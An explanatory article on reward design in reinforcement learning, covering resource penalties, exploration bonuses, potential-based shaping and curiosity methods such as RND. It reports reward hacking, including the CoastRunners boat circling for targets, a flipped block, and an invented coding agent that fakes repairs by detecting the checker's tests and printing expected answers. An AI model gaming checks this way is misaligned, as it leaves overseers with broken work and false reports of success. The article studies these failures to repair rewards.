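# Designing reward functions that balance exploration against resource cost: how they are gamed and how they are repaired

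## How a reward function sets a price on resources and exploration

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a traffic simulator or a programmer's terminal, and a rule called the reward function scores each step or the final outcome. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total score. In many projects, a person writes the reward function by hand.

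Designers usually care about resource use as well as success, so they subtract a penalty for the computing time, fuel or money the agent uses. They may also add a small bonus for trying unfamiliar things before the agent settles into a habit. The reward function combines these terms into a single number, and training responds only to that number. A badly chosen penalty can produce an agent that gives up on hard tasks, or one that fakes its results because faking uses fewer resources than doing the task.

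### The agent, its return and the usual sum

The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, and the policy is what training changes. One attempt at the task, from a starting position to a finish or a time limit, is an episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

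G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts for 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting therefore mildly penalizes time, even when the reward function has no term for it. But it only shrinks the rewards the agent earns, so a long failed attempt that earns nothing is penalized no more than a short one.

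Charges that designers write by hand mostly work by subtraction instead. The typical sum is

R = task credit + b × novelty − c × resources used

Task credit is the reward for results. The middle term is an exploration bonus, extra reward for visiting or learning about something new, and b sets its size. The resource price c is the reward the agent loses for each unit of a resource it uses: a second, a joule, a call to a software tool, or a token (a word fragment that a language model reads or writes). Many designers set b to zero, which leaves only the task credit and the resource charge.

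Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard practice problem, has one of the simplest reward functions of this kind. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 × a² at every step, where a is the force it applies. The language-model agents in *MAGE* (2026) earn 10 for success and −10 for failure, lose 0.5 for invalid actions, and lose up to 1 more as a response grows from half the permitted length to the full length. Winning earns 20 points more than losing, so a full-length response earns more on average than a half-length one only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points.

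Some reward functions penalize resource use only when the agent succeeds. In *FrogNano* (2026), for example, a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if it solves a task within N tokens. If it solves the task using more tokens, the reward is 1 − α ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens it wrote and α sets the severity of the penalty.

### What a price does to exploration

A penalty on resource use can suppress two kinds of exploration. Exploration in training means trying varied behaviour so that the learning algorithm can find out what works. Exploration within a task means spending steps or resources on gathering information before acting, as when a programmer runs a test before changing the code. A fully trained agent may still explore a lot within its tasks, even though it has stopped learning.

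Until the mountain car first reaches the goal in training, it has experienced the penalty for accelerating at every step but never the 100-point reward. Based on that experience, the best policy is to stand still and score 0. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, ran two versions of a then-standard learning algorithm on this task, a thousand times each, with a limit of 50,000 steps. The car reached the goal in 22% of trials when the algorithm added random noise to its actions, and in 42% when it added the noise to the policy's internal parameters. A search method that ignored the reward while exploring reached the goal in fewer than 4,000 steps on average, while its policies were still essentially random.

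That experiment compares different search methods, not the same learner with and without the energy charge, so it doesn't show that the charge is the cause. Still, near-random search solves the problem easily, and the numbers fit well with Colas and colleagues' explanation that early learning pushes the car towards staying still.

Within a task, a price works more directly. If each look for information lowers the reward, the agent should look only when it expects to gain more task credit than it loses, which is often what the designer wants. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) asked a language model factual questions and let it retrieve a document before answering. Retrieval multiplied its reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Always retrieving raised accuracy from 23% to 58% but lowered the average reward from 0.226 to 0.213. The best rule is to retrieve only when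 the chance of a right answer with the document, multiplied by the factor, is at least the chance of a right answer without the document.

To apply that rule, the agent has to know how likely it is to be right already, and a reward that includes costs doesn't reliably teach it that. In another task, Ding and colleagues had the model load a data file of unknown format. It could either test its guesses about the format or run its code straight away, and they varied the relative cost of the two. After reinforcement learning on a reward that included these costs, the model always tested first, at every cost ratio. When they also gave it explicit estimates of the likely formats, its behaviour changed with the cost ratio, but average reward rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268.

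The two kinds of exploration also interact. Gathering information is worthwhile only if the agent then uses it well, and early in training it doesn't. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) studied agents that play a series of episodes in an unfamiliar environment and try to maximise their total reward. One environment is a row of slot machines in which the first always pays better than average, though less than the best possible. An untrained agent can't reliably return to a good machine after finding it, so trying the others lowers its total. It therefore learns to stay with the first machine, and never gets the practice that would have made trying the others worthwhile.

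On that problem, an established method, RL², averaged 56 points. Norman and Clune's alternative, which trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit and then combines them, averaged 128. The only deterrent to exploring was the reward the agent gave up while doing so, because the reward function included no penalty for exploration. When Norman and Clune altered two of their environments so that exploring no longer meant giving up early reward, the established methods improved significantly. This is better evidence about the cause than the mountain car example provides.

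### An invented example

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how a price selects behaviour. An agent has to repair a faulty program, and a working repair pays 1. It can guess at the fault, which uses 5 units of some resource and succeeds half the time. It can investigate first, which uses 15 units in all and succeeds 90% of the time. Or it can give up, use nothing and score 0. There is no exploration bonus. At a price of c per unit, the expected rewards are:

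- investigate: 0.9 − 15c
- guess: 0.5 − 5c
- give up: 0

Investigating raises expected success by 0.4 and uses 10 more units than guessing, so it earns more reward when the price c is below 0.4/10 = 0.04. Guessing earns more than giving up when 5c is less than 0.5, so c must be below 0.1. An agent that maximises reward therefore investigates below 0.04, guesses between 0.04 and 0.1, and gives up above 0.1. Its behaviour changes only at these thresholds, so raising the price from 0.01 to 0.03 has no effect, but raising it to 0.05 stops the investigating entirely.

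Suppose that early in training the agent investigates clumsily and succeeds only 55% of the time. At a price of 0.02, it scores 0.25 for investigating and 0.40 for guessing, so training pushes it towards guessing, even though skilled investigation would eventually score 0.60. An exploration bonus of 0.2 would raise the beginner's score for investigating to 0.45, above the score for guessing. But if the bonus stays in place once the agent is skilled, the agent keeps investigating up to a price of 0.06, past the point where the information is worth the resources it uses.

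The first threshold also depends heavily on how often guesses succeed. If they succeeded 85% of the time, investigating would earn more reward than guessing only below 0.005. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether programs were correct and gave it a sandbox for running its own tests. Because 85% of the programs in the training data were faulty, always guessing "faulty" would have been right 85% of the time. When the reward depended on the verdict alone, the model's tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one. Its training reward rose, but its validation accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. Under a better reward, a constant penalty for length still reduced the median number of turns from 10 to 7, and the share of faulty programs for which the model found a failing input fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

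Giving up also happens in real training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a small reasoning model on mathematics with a reward that depended on the length of both right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to between 62% and 66%, and average output shrank from about 5,550 tokens to fewer than 1,500. One of their two runs that applied the length term only to right answers also collapsed, so the term on wrong answers does not fully explain the problem. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a similar decline to near-trivial outputs in a setting where short wrong answers were not penalized.

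If only successful attempts are charged, as in *FrogNano*, the expected rewards with the invented numbers become 0.9 × (1 − 15c) for investigating and 0.5 × (1 − 5c) for guessing. Giving up is then the best option only above a price of 0.2, instead of 0.1. But guessing becomes better than investigating at a slightly lower price than before, about 0.036, because an approach that succeeds more often is also charged more often.

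### When the checker can be fooled

So far, the agent has earned its 1 only for a repair that works, but real reward functions rarely measure success so exactly. The true objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Training uses a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for the true objective. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), the true reward is not directly accessible in practice, so people either write a substitute by hand or infer one from human judgements.

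*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should carry a mug to another place within a certain time without breaking anything. A reward function for this task might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. That function has no direct penalty for breaking the mug, and its penalty for slowness gives the robot a reason to hurry.

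A difference between the proxy reward and the true objective is a reward misspecification only when it changes which behaviour scores best. Misspecification can lead to specification gaming, where the agent scores well on the written objective without achieving what its designers meant to measure. Researchers also call this reward hacking or proxy gaming. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) summarises a formal definition under which any non-trivial proxy leaves room for it. The general pattern is Goodhart's law: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure.

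Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm whose task was to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. They attribute the failure to the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which did its job. A weaker algorithm might never have found the trick, so a reward function that worked with one generation of agents may fail with the next. The problem persists, and according to *CheatBench* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis corrects coding agents' scores for it.

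A fourth option for the agent in the invented example is to fake a repair, perhaps by writing code that recognises the checker's tests and prints the expected answers. This uses 1 unit, passes the checker 80% of the time, and leaves the program as broken as before. Its expected reward is 0.8 − c.

| Price per unit | Investigate | Guess | Give up | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
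| 0.005 | 0.825 | 0.475 | 0 | 0.795 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.12 | −0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.68 |

Faking earns more reward than investigating when 0.8 − c exceeds 0.9 − 15c, which happens once the resource penalty c exceeds 0.1/14, or about 0.007. With no penalty, investigating earns more because it passes the checker more often. The checker has the same flaw in both cases, but the flaw harms the best policy only when resource use is penalized.

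A fake can earn more reward than honest investigation even when the price is correct. Suppose each unit costs the designers 0.02. Investigation is then worth 0.60 to them and the fake is worth −0.02, yet the fake earns a proxy reward of 0.78. A resource charge favours whatever passes the checker with few resources, and an exploit that skips the work will often use few. A higher price therefore calls for a better checker. At a price of c per unit, honest investigation stays ahead only if fakes pass less often than 0.9 − 14c, which is 62% of the time at a price of 0.02 and 34% at 0.04. Charging only for success barely helps here, since the checker counts a passing fake as a success. The price above which the fake earns more than investigation rises only from 0.0071 to 0.0079.

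### Where the sum can fail

This kind of objective can fail because its measure of results, its measure of resources, or the exchange rate between them is wrong.

The fake repair exploits how results are measured, as did a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus targets instead of finishing. Deng and colleagues' verdict-only reward had the same kind of flaw, which they partly fixed by rewarding evidence. A correct verdict of "faulty" now earns only 0.05 on its own, and an input that breaks the program earns a further 0.75. But a correct verdict of "accepted" still earns the full 1 without evidence, because failing to find a fault doesn't prove that there isn't one.

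A resource penalty fails when it measures something other than what its designers care about. The length penalty in *FrogNano* counts the tokens the agent writes, including its commands, but not the tools' output. Under that penalty alone, a command that starts an hour of computation is penalized no more than one of the same length that finishes at once. *FrogNano* also limits time and the number of turns, and an agent that solves the task but hits one of these limits gets half the reward. A limit entirely separate from the reward is a budget constraint. In Mountain Car, the penalty depends on the square of the force, so two steps at half throttle are together penalized half as much as one step at full throttle. Apart from discounting, taking longer carries no penalty.

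The rate of exchange is usually the hardest part to justify. Half-Cheetah, another standard problem that Colas and colleagues used, rewards a simulated two-legged runner at each step with its forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared size of its joint torques. Nothing about running determines that 0.1. In Mountain Car, the same coefficient deducts 99.9 points for full throttle over a whole episode of 999 steps, almost exactly the value of the prize. Deng and colleagues tried two penalties for accepting a faulty program. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.5 made the model's acceptances more reliable on hard problems (81% of them correct, up from 78%), but the model then recognised only 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%. They chose 0 because rejecting correct programs also does harm.

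Even a well-chosen rate can be wrong for a particular task. At a rate of 0.05, the agent in the invented example guesses, which is sensible if a repair is worth 1. If one fault in the batch matters ten times as much, investigating it is worth 9 − 0.75 = 8.25 to the designers, while guessing is worth only 4.75. The agent will still guess as long as the reward function gives 1 for every repair.

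## Progress bonuses in a boat race and a bicycle simulator

A reward function can also go wrong by rewarding signs of progress. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, an agent has almost nothing to learn from early in training, as with the mountain car that has never reached its goal. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, which is extra reward meant to speed up learning, not to express a goal. In two early cases, rewards for progress meant that agents earned more reward by going in circles than by reaching the goal. A theorem from 1999 explains how to avoid this, but its limits matter a good deal for resource charges.

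### Two agents that went in circles

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on that score, assuming it would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

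OpenAI adds that circling earned more under its chosen score than a boat could earn by completing the course in the normal way. It suggests learning from human demonstrations, collecting human feedback, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. These are research directions, and OpenAI reports no test of them on CoastRunners.

The bicycle example predates the boat race. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 theorem, quotes their explanation that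 the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

Suppose each metre towards the goal earns 1 point and each metre away earns 0. A rider who goes one metre forward and one metre back earns 1 point per lap and can repeat this indefinitely. Riding straight to a goal 10 metres away earns 10 points in total.

A prize for arriving helps only if it is large enough. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and one metre per step, a rider who is one metre short of the goal can earn a discounted total of 49.75 by shuttling back and forth. Arriving earns 1 for the last metre plus the prize, so the prize has to exceed 48.75. At γ = 0.999, it has to exceed 498.75.

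A time penalty doesn't necessarily stop the looping either. In Klassen's version, the rider loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for a move in the right direction. One move forward and one back then earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the rider still gains from every lap. The penalty would have to exceed 1.5 per move to make the loop unprofitable, and a penalty based on the value of time may not be that large.

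### A bonus that cancels itself

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s (each situation the agent can be in) a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then earns a shaping reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary reward. Without discounting, the agent earns reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back.

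The proof takes only a few lines. Add up the shaping rewards over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_N, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. The starting potential doesn't depend on the policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the final term vanishes if the episode goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. It is also zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential. In either case, the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

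Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make an inferior policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that lacked this form.

Setting Φ to minus the distance to the goal in metres repairs the bicycle's reward. Without discounting, a metre towards the goal now earns 1, a metre away earns −1, and a lap earns 0. In Klassen's version, a move forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4, so the lap earns −2, the same as the original penalty for two moves.

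Discounting makes the repair look weaker than it is. With γ = 0.99 and a start 10 metres from the goal, riding one metre forward earns 1.09 in shaping reward and riding back loses 0.90. With the second move discounted, the lap earns 0.199. But repeating the lap forever earns a discounted total of 10, the same as riding straight to the goal or standing still forever at 0.1 per step. Since the shaping reward is equal for all three, only the ordinary reward affects which is best.

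The potential can change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect on every update as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are. A potential is thus a first guess that experience can correct. The ideal guess is the return the best policy would get from each state, but even a rough estimate can speed up learning substantially.

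One of Ng and colleagues' test problems resembles a boat race with targets. An agent on a grid had to collect numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. Ng and colleagues based the potential on the number of flags collected so far, so crossing the same square again did not count as new progress.

### Where the episode stops

The guarantee depends on a condition on the final term, γᴺΦ(s_N), that real training often breaks. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the zero-reward state and 100 + 10γ for entering the other. It prefers the zero-reward state whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10, which covers almost any discount factor a designer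 would use.

Cutting an episode off after a fixed number of steps causes the same problem, because the agent's state at the cut-off becomes an end state. With γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the final potential remains in the sum after 500 steps, so the distortion may be negligible. Without discounting (γ = 1), the distortion does not shrink, however late the cut-off. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1.

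Grześ proposes treating the potential as zero wherever an episode ends, even if the same state has a different potential when an episode passes through it. In his example, both end states then get the same shaping reward, so the agent prefers the one that earns 100.

The remedy can still produce odd signals. Suppose the rider falls off 5 metres from the goal and the fall ends the episode. Its potential jumps from −5 to 0, so it receives a shaping reward of 5 when it falls. Its total shaping reward is correct, because it equals the total for arriving, but the learner first has to work out that falling wasn't an achievement.

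Always setting the final potential to zero also removes guidance in tasks where only reaching the goal earns ordinary reward. Every failed episode from the same start then has the same return, whether the agent nearly arrived or went nowhere. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes. This gives up the guarantee but provides a signal from near misses, which may be reasonable if the designers then judge the finished policy by the ordinary reward alone.

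### Why the theorem can't fix a wrong goal or a resource charge

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the ordinary reward, even if that ranking is bad. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. That description fits if the ordinary reward is for finishing the race, but OpenAI trained the agent on the game's score, which did not directly reward progress around the course. If a designer had kept that score and added a potential for progress, circling in the lagoon would still have scored best. The designer has to reward finishing the race before the targets can become a harmless guide to the finish.

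A resource penalty normally can't take this form for the same reason. Designers penalize energy use or tool calls so that an agent that uses less will rank higher, but a term of this form can't affect the ranking.

Suppose the repair agent in the invented example has its penalty of 0.02 per unit written as a potential, equal to −0.02 times the units used so far. Each unit lowers the potential by 0.02, so the agent at first loses the same amount as under the original penalty, and an investigation that uses 15 units loses 0.30. But the potential has to be zero at the end, so the last step gives back the whole 0.30. Investigating is then worth 0.90 and guessing 0.50, the same as with no penalty. If the last step doesn't give back the 0.30, the penalty works as intended, but the theorem no longer applies.

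A designer can safely write a reward term as a potential if the term is only a training aid. Exploration bonuses often are, and *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert them into potentials. For any other added term, someone has to decide whether it belongs to the goal, which is why a later audit of driving rewards included a check for unsafe shaping.

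### Rewarding a search agent for useful evidence

Language-model agents also get little early feedback. An agent that searches the web or a database several times before answering a question may learn only whether its final answer was right, not which search helped. In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a potential to reward each search. They trained agents to answer factual questions with up to four rounds of Wikipedia searches, and an exact match with an accepted answer earned a reward of 1.

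The potential is the logarithm of the probability that a "teacher" model gives to the accepted answers, based on everything in the conversation so far. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent, which they usually replaced with a newer copy every 200 training steps. After each search, the agent receives

Δ = α[Φ(after the search) − Φ(before the search)]

where α sets the size of the shaping reward. With α = 0.1, for example, a search that raises the probability of a right answer from 10% to 40% earns 0.14. If the next search is misleading and lowers the probability to 10% again, the agent loses the 0.14.

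Xie and colleagues compared this with PPO, a standard training algorithm, with a reward only for the final answer. They also tested GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question, and a version of PPO with fixed bonuses for searches. For the larger model in the table, every search that ran without an error earned the fixed bonus, even if it found nothing useful. The figures are exact-match percentages averaged across seven sets of questions.

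| Training reward and algorithm | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only, PPO | 37.3 | 30.2 |
| Final answer only, GRPO | 28.5 | 30.9 |
| Fixed search bonuses, PPO | 29.5 | 28.2 |
| TIPS | 41.7 | 33.6 |

The largest gains came on questions that require several linked facts. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the larger model scored 17.1%, compared with 8.9% under PPO. On Natural Questions, which consists of ordinary search queries, it scored 43.4%, compared with 42.0% under PPO. Across five models, the average score was 7% to 34% higher than under PPO, in relative terms. Scoring the searches added about 12% to the computation in each training step.

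The fixed bonuses resemble the targets in CoastRunners, since an agent can earn one again with each further search. Their poor results are consistent with that flaw, but they don't show that the agents searched in loops. Xie and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a bonus only when a search raised the teacher's probability above its previous maximum, and never penalized a setback. On the larger model it scored 35.2%, below plain PPO. An agent can't exploit that reward by going back and forth, so the low score must have another cause. Xie and colleagues suggest that the reward discards useful information about bad searches.

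The choice of potential mattered much more than you would expect from the theorem alone. With a different model as the teacher, the 7-billion-parameter agent's score fell to 30% or lower, well below its score without shaping. The size of the reward also mattered. With average shaping rewards between 0.3 and 1 per search, the gain shrank to 3% for that agent, and a 4-billion-parameter model did 3% worse than under PPO. An ideal learner would find the same best policy in all these cases, but a real one has limited training time and noisy estimates, so a poor potential can mislead it for the whole run.

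The argument that TIPS leaves the goal unchanged also has a gap. The proof assumes that the final potential is zero. Xie and colleagues write that subtracting a constant can always ensure this, but one constant can't do so when episodes end with evidence of different strengths. The pseudocode they give to explain the computing cost has no step that sets the final potential to zero. If their training code works the same way, the agent keeps a reward for ending with evidence that makes the right answer likely, even if it then answers wrongly.

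That may be worth rewarding, and the reward is small next to the 1 for a right answer, but it would still interfere with a penalty on searches. With α = 0.1, a search that raises the probability from 40% to 80% earns a shaping reward of about 0.07. An agent penalized 0.05 per search would therefore make that search even if it already had the answer and the evidence could not change it.

The teacher's probabilities are only a proxy for useful evidence. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a search returned the correct answer, *Watchmen*, but still received a slightly negative reward, which they think may be noise. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) calls such estimates potentially unreliable and replaces them with a direct test. After each search, a separate model writes an answer from the evidence collected so far, and the searching agent's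 reward is the change in the answer's score.

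## Curiosity bonuses and agents that watch noise

Designers use an exploration bonus, which rewards novelty wherever the agent finds it, when the task reward is so sparse that the agent won't find it by random trial and error. Unlike a progress reward such as the bicycle's, the bonus doesn't require the designer to know roughly where the goal is.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

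### When a visit pays for itself

The simplest bonus depends on the number of visits. If the agent has been to a place N times, including this one, it receives b/√N. Suppose the reward function also subtracts c for the resources each visit uses. The bonus is at least as large as this penalty as long as N is at most (b/c)². With b = 1 and c = 0.1, that is 100 visits. With c = 0.5 it is 4, so a penalty five times as large cuts the visits by a factor of 25. Researchers have also used b/N, which gives limits of 10 and 2.

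The limit is the same whether or not the place holds anything useful. A hundred visits to an empty corner use resources worth 10, while reaching a goal might earn a reward of only 1. By choosing b, the designer in effect sets this limit for every place the agent might look, and doubling b quadruples the number of visits.

Counting also works only if the agent returns to the same place. In a video game, almost every image differs slightly from the last, so the count N stays at 1 and the bonus never fades. One remedy is to estimate a "pseudo-count" from how closely an image resembles earlier ones.

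The other main kind of bonus rewards prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next, and the bonus grows with the model's error. In a predictable place the error shrinks as the model learns, so the bonus fades much as a count bonus does. Random noise never becomes predictable, so the bonus for watching it doesn't fade.

Suppose an agent can watch a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random. The best guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. If that error is the bonus and each look carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent earns a net 0.15 per look for as long as it watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever is worth 15 in total. A penalty above 0.25 would stop this, but it would also stop the agent from studying any learnable place once its error there had fallen to 0.25. If the screen showed 0 or 10 instead, the penalty would have to exceed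 25.

### The television in the maze

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed it in their experiments on video games, where curiosity worked surprisingly well. Agents that never saw the score during training still outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agent encoded the images. Burda and colleagues suggest this is because designers lay out games so that new sights and points tend to come together.

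To test this, they added a television to the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning under both versions of the bonus, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran for long enough.

This failure can also occur without true randomness. A model that is too simple, or that lacks information about part of the environment, will keep making errors that further visits don't reduce.

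### Random network distillation

In the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a prediction problem that always has a fixed answer. Their method, RND, works as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and never train it. It turns each image into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same image always produces the same list.
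2. Train a second network to reproduce the first network's output on images that the agent has seen.
3. At each step, measure the squared difference between the two outputs for the new image. The difference tends to be small for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones.
4. Rescale this difference, so that its typical size stays steady during training, and add it to the game's reward.

For example, nobody can predict whether a tossed coin will land heads, but the first network's output for an image of heads never changes. The second network soon learns the outputs for both heads and tails, so the bonus fades.

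RND also carries the bonus total past "game over", since otherwise the agent would become too cautious to try risky routes. It ends the score total there because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. All three trained agents were based on PPO, the standard training algorithm from the search-agent experiments.

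| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 |
| PPO with no bonus | 2,497 |
| PPO with a prediction-error bonus | 400 |
| Best earlier result in the comparison | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

One long run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and scored 17,500. Results in other games were mixed. In Venture, RND scored 1,859 and plain PPO scored 0, but in Solaris RND did slightly worse than PPO, and in Pitfall! neither found any positive reward.

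Prediction error scored low because the game software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through. The trained agent went back and forth between two rooms, collecting a bonus for an error it could never eliminate, as it would in front of a noisy television.

Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because the agent seldom survives long enough to reach them.

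The agent was also bad at saving resources. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish, the agent must leave two of the easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for exploring behind the final doors was too small and too distant to make the agent save its keys.

### Rewarding learning instead of surprise

These results date from 2018, and later tests showed that RND also has trouble with noise. Unlike a coin toss, television static produces a new image with every frame, so the second network keeps receiving unfamiliar images. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) used a maze in which the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. RND gave its largest bonuses for watching. Of the curiosity methods tested, only a modified version of RND beat an agent with no bonus, and by a moderate margin.

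*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to everything the agent observed in one room of a four-room maze. PPO with RND spent two to four times as long in that room as a goal-directed method, and its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed method. PPO with RND still visited 91% of the possible states, while the goal-directed method visited 36%, because each value of the random number counted as a separate state. Judging exploration by coverage would therefore have favored the agent that spent more time on noise.

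Another approach, dating to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, rewards the agent for improving its predictions. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) subtracts from the prediction error the part that would remain however long the model trained. The reward for watching the random screen is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Since nobody knows the remaining error in advance, a second network estimates it during training. The paper's agent learned a more accurate model of its surroundings than agents with prediction-error, count or RND bonuses, though only in a deliberately small grid world.

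Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the fall in error since the model's last update and report gains in a 3D maze and in Atari games. They prove that, under certain assumptions, including a simple form of noise, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. They still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model's measured error can stay the same while the model changes internally, in which case a reward based on falling error registers no progress.

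Even with a perfect measure of learning, the agent could study something unrelated to its task, so filtering out noise doesn't determine how valuable exploration is.

### Three ways to limit the bonus

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that count, prediction-error and RND bonuses can all change which policy is best. The simplest repair is to fade the bonus out during training. In the counting example, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 reduces the limit from 100 visits to 25. Once b reaches zero, the task reward alone determines which policy is best. But the agent may not have found anything useful by then, and it may not be able to unlearn habits that the bonus encouraged.

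A potential-based bonus, the form the shaping theorem allows, gives a stronger guarantee. Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to bonuses that depend on the agent's history, as novelty does, with an added condition on how episodes end. Such a bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged, so an agent that has converged on one of them can't be exploiting the bonus. Looking at the random screen a hundred times would bring no lasting gain, and the agent would still lose 10 for the resources.

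That guarantee applies only to a fully trained agent. An agent still in training can waste time on noise before it learns that the gains don't last. Such a bonus also can't reward exploration that the designers want the agent to keep doing after training, such as running a test before changing a program.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, use a constraint instead. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), maximises task reward plus bonus on the condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that maximum, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward only and uses it for comparison. The exploring policy maximises

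(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

If the agent earns less task reward than the comparison policy, α rises, which gives the task reward more weight relative to the bonus. If the agent earns more, α falls. At α = 3, the task reward counts four times as heavily as at α = 0.

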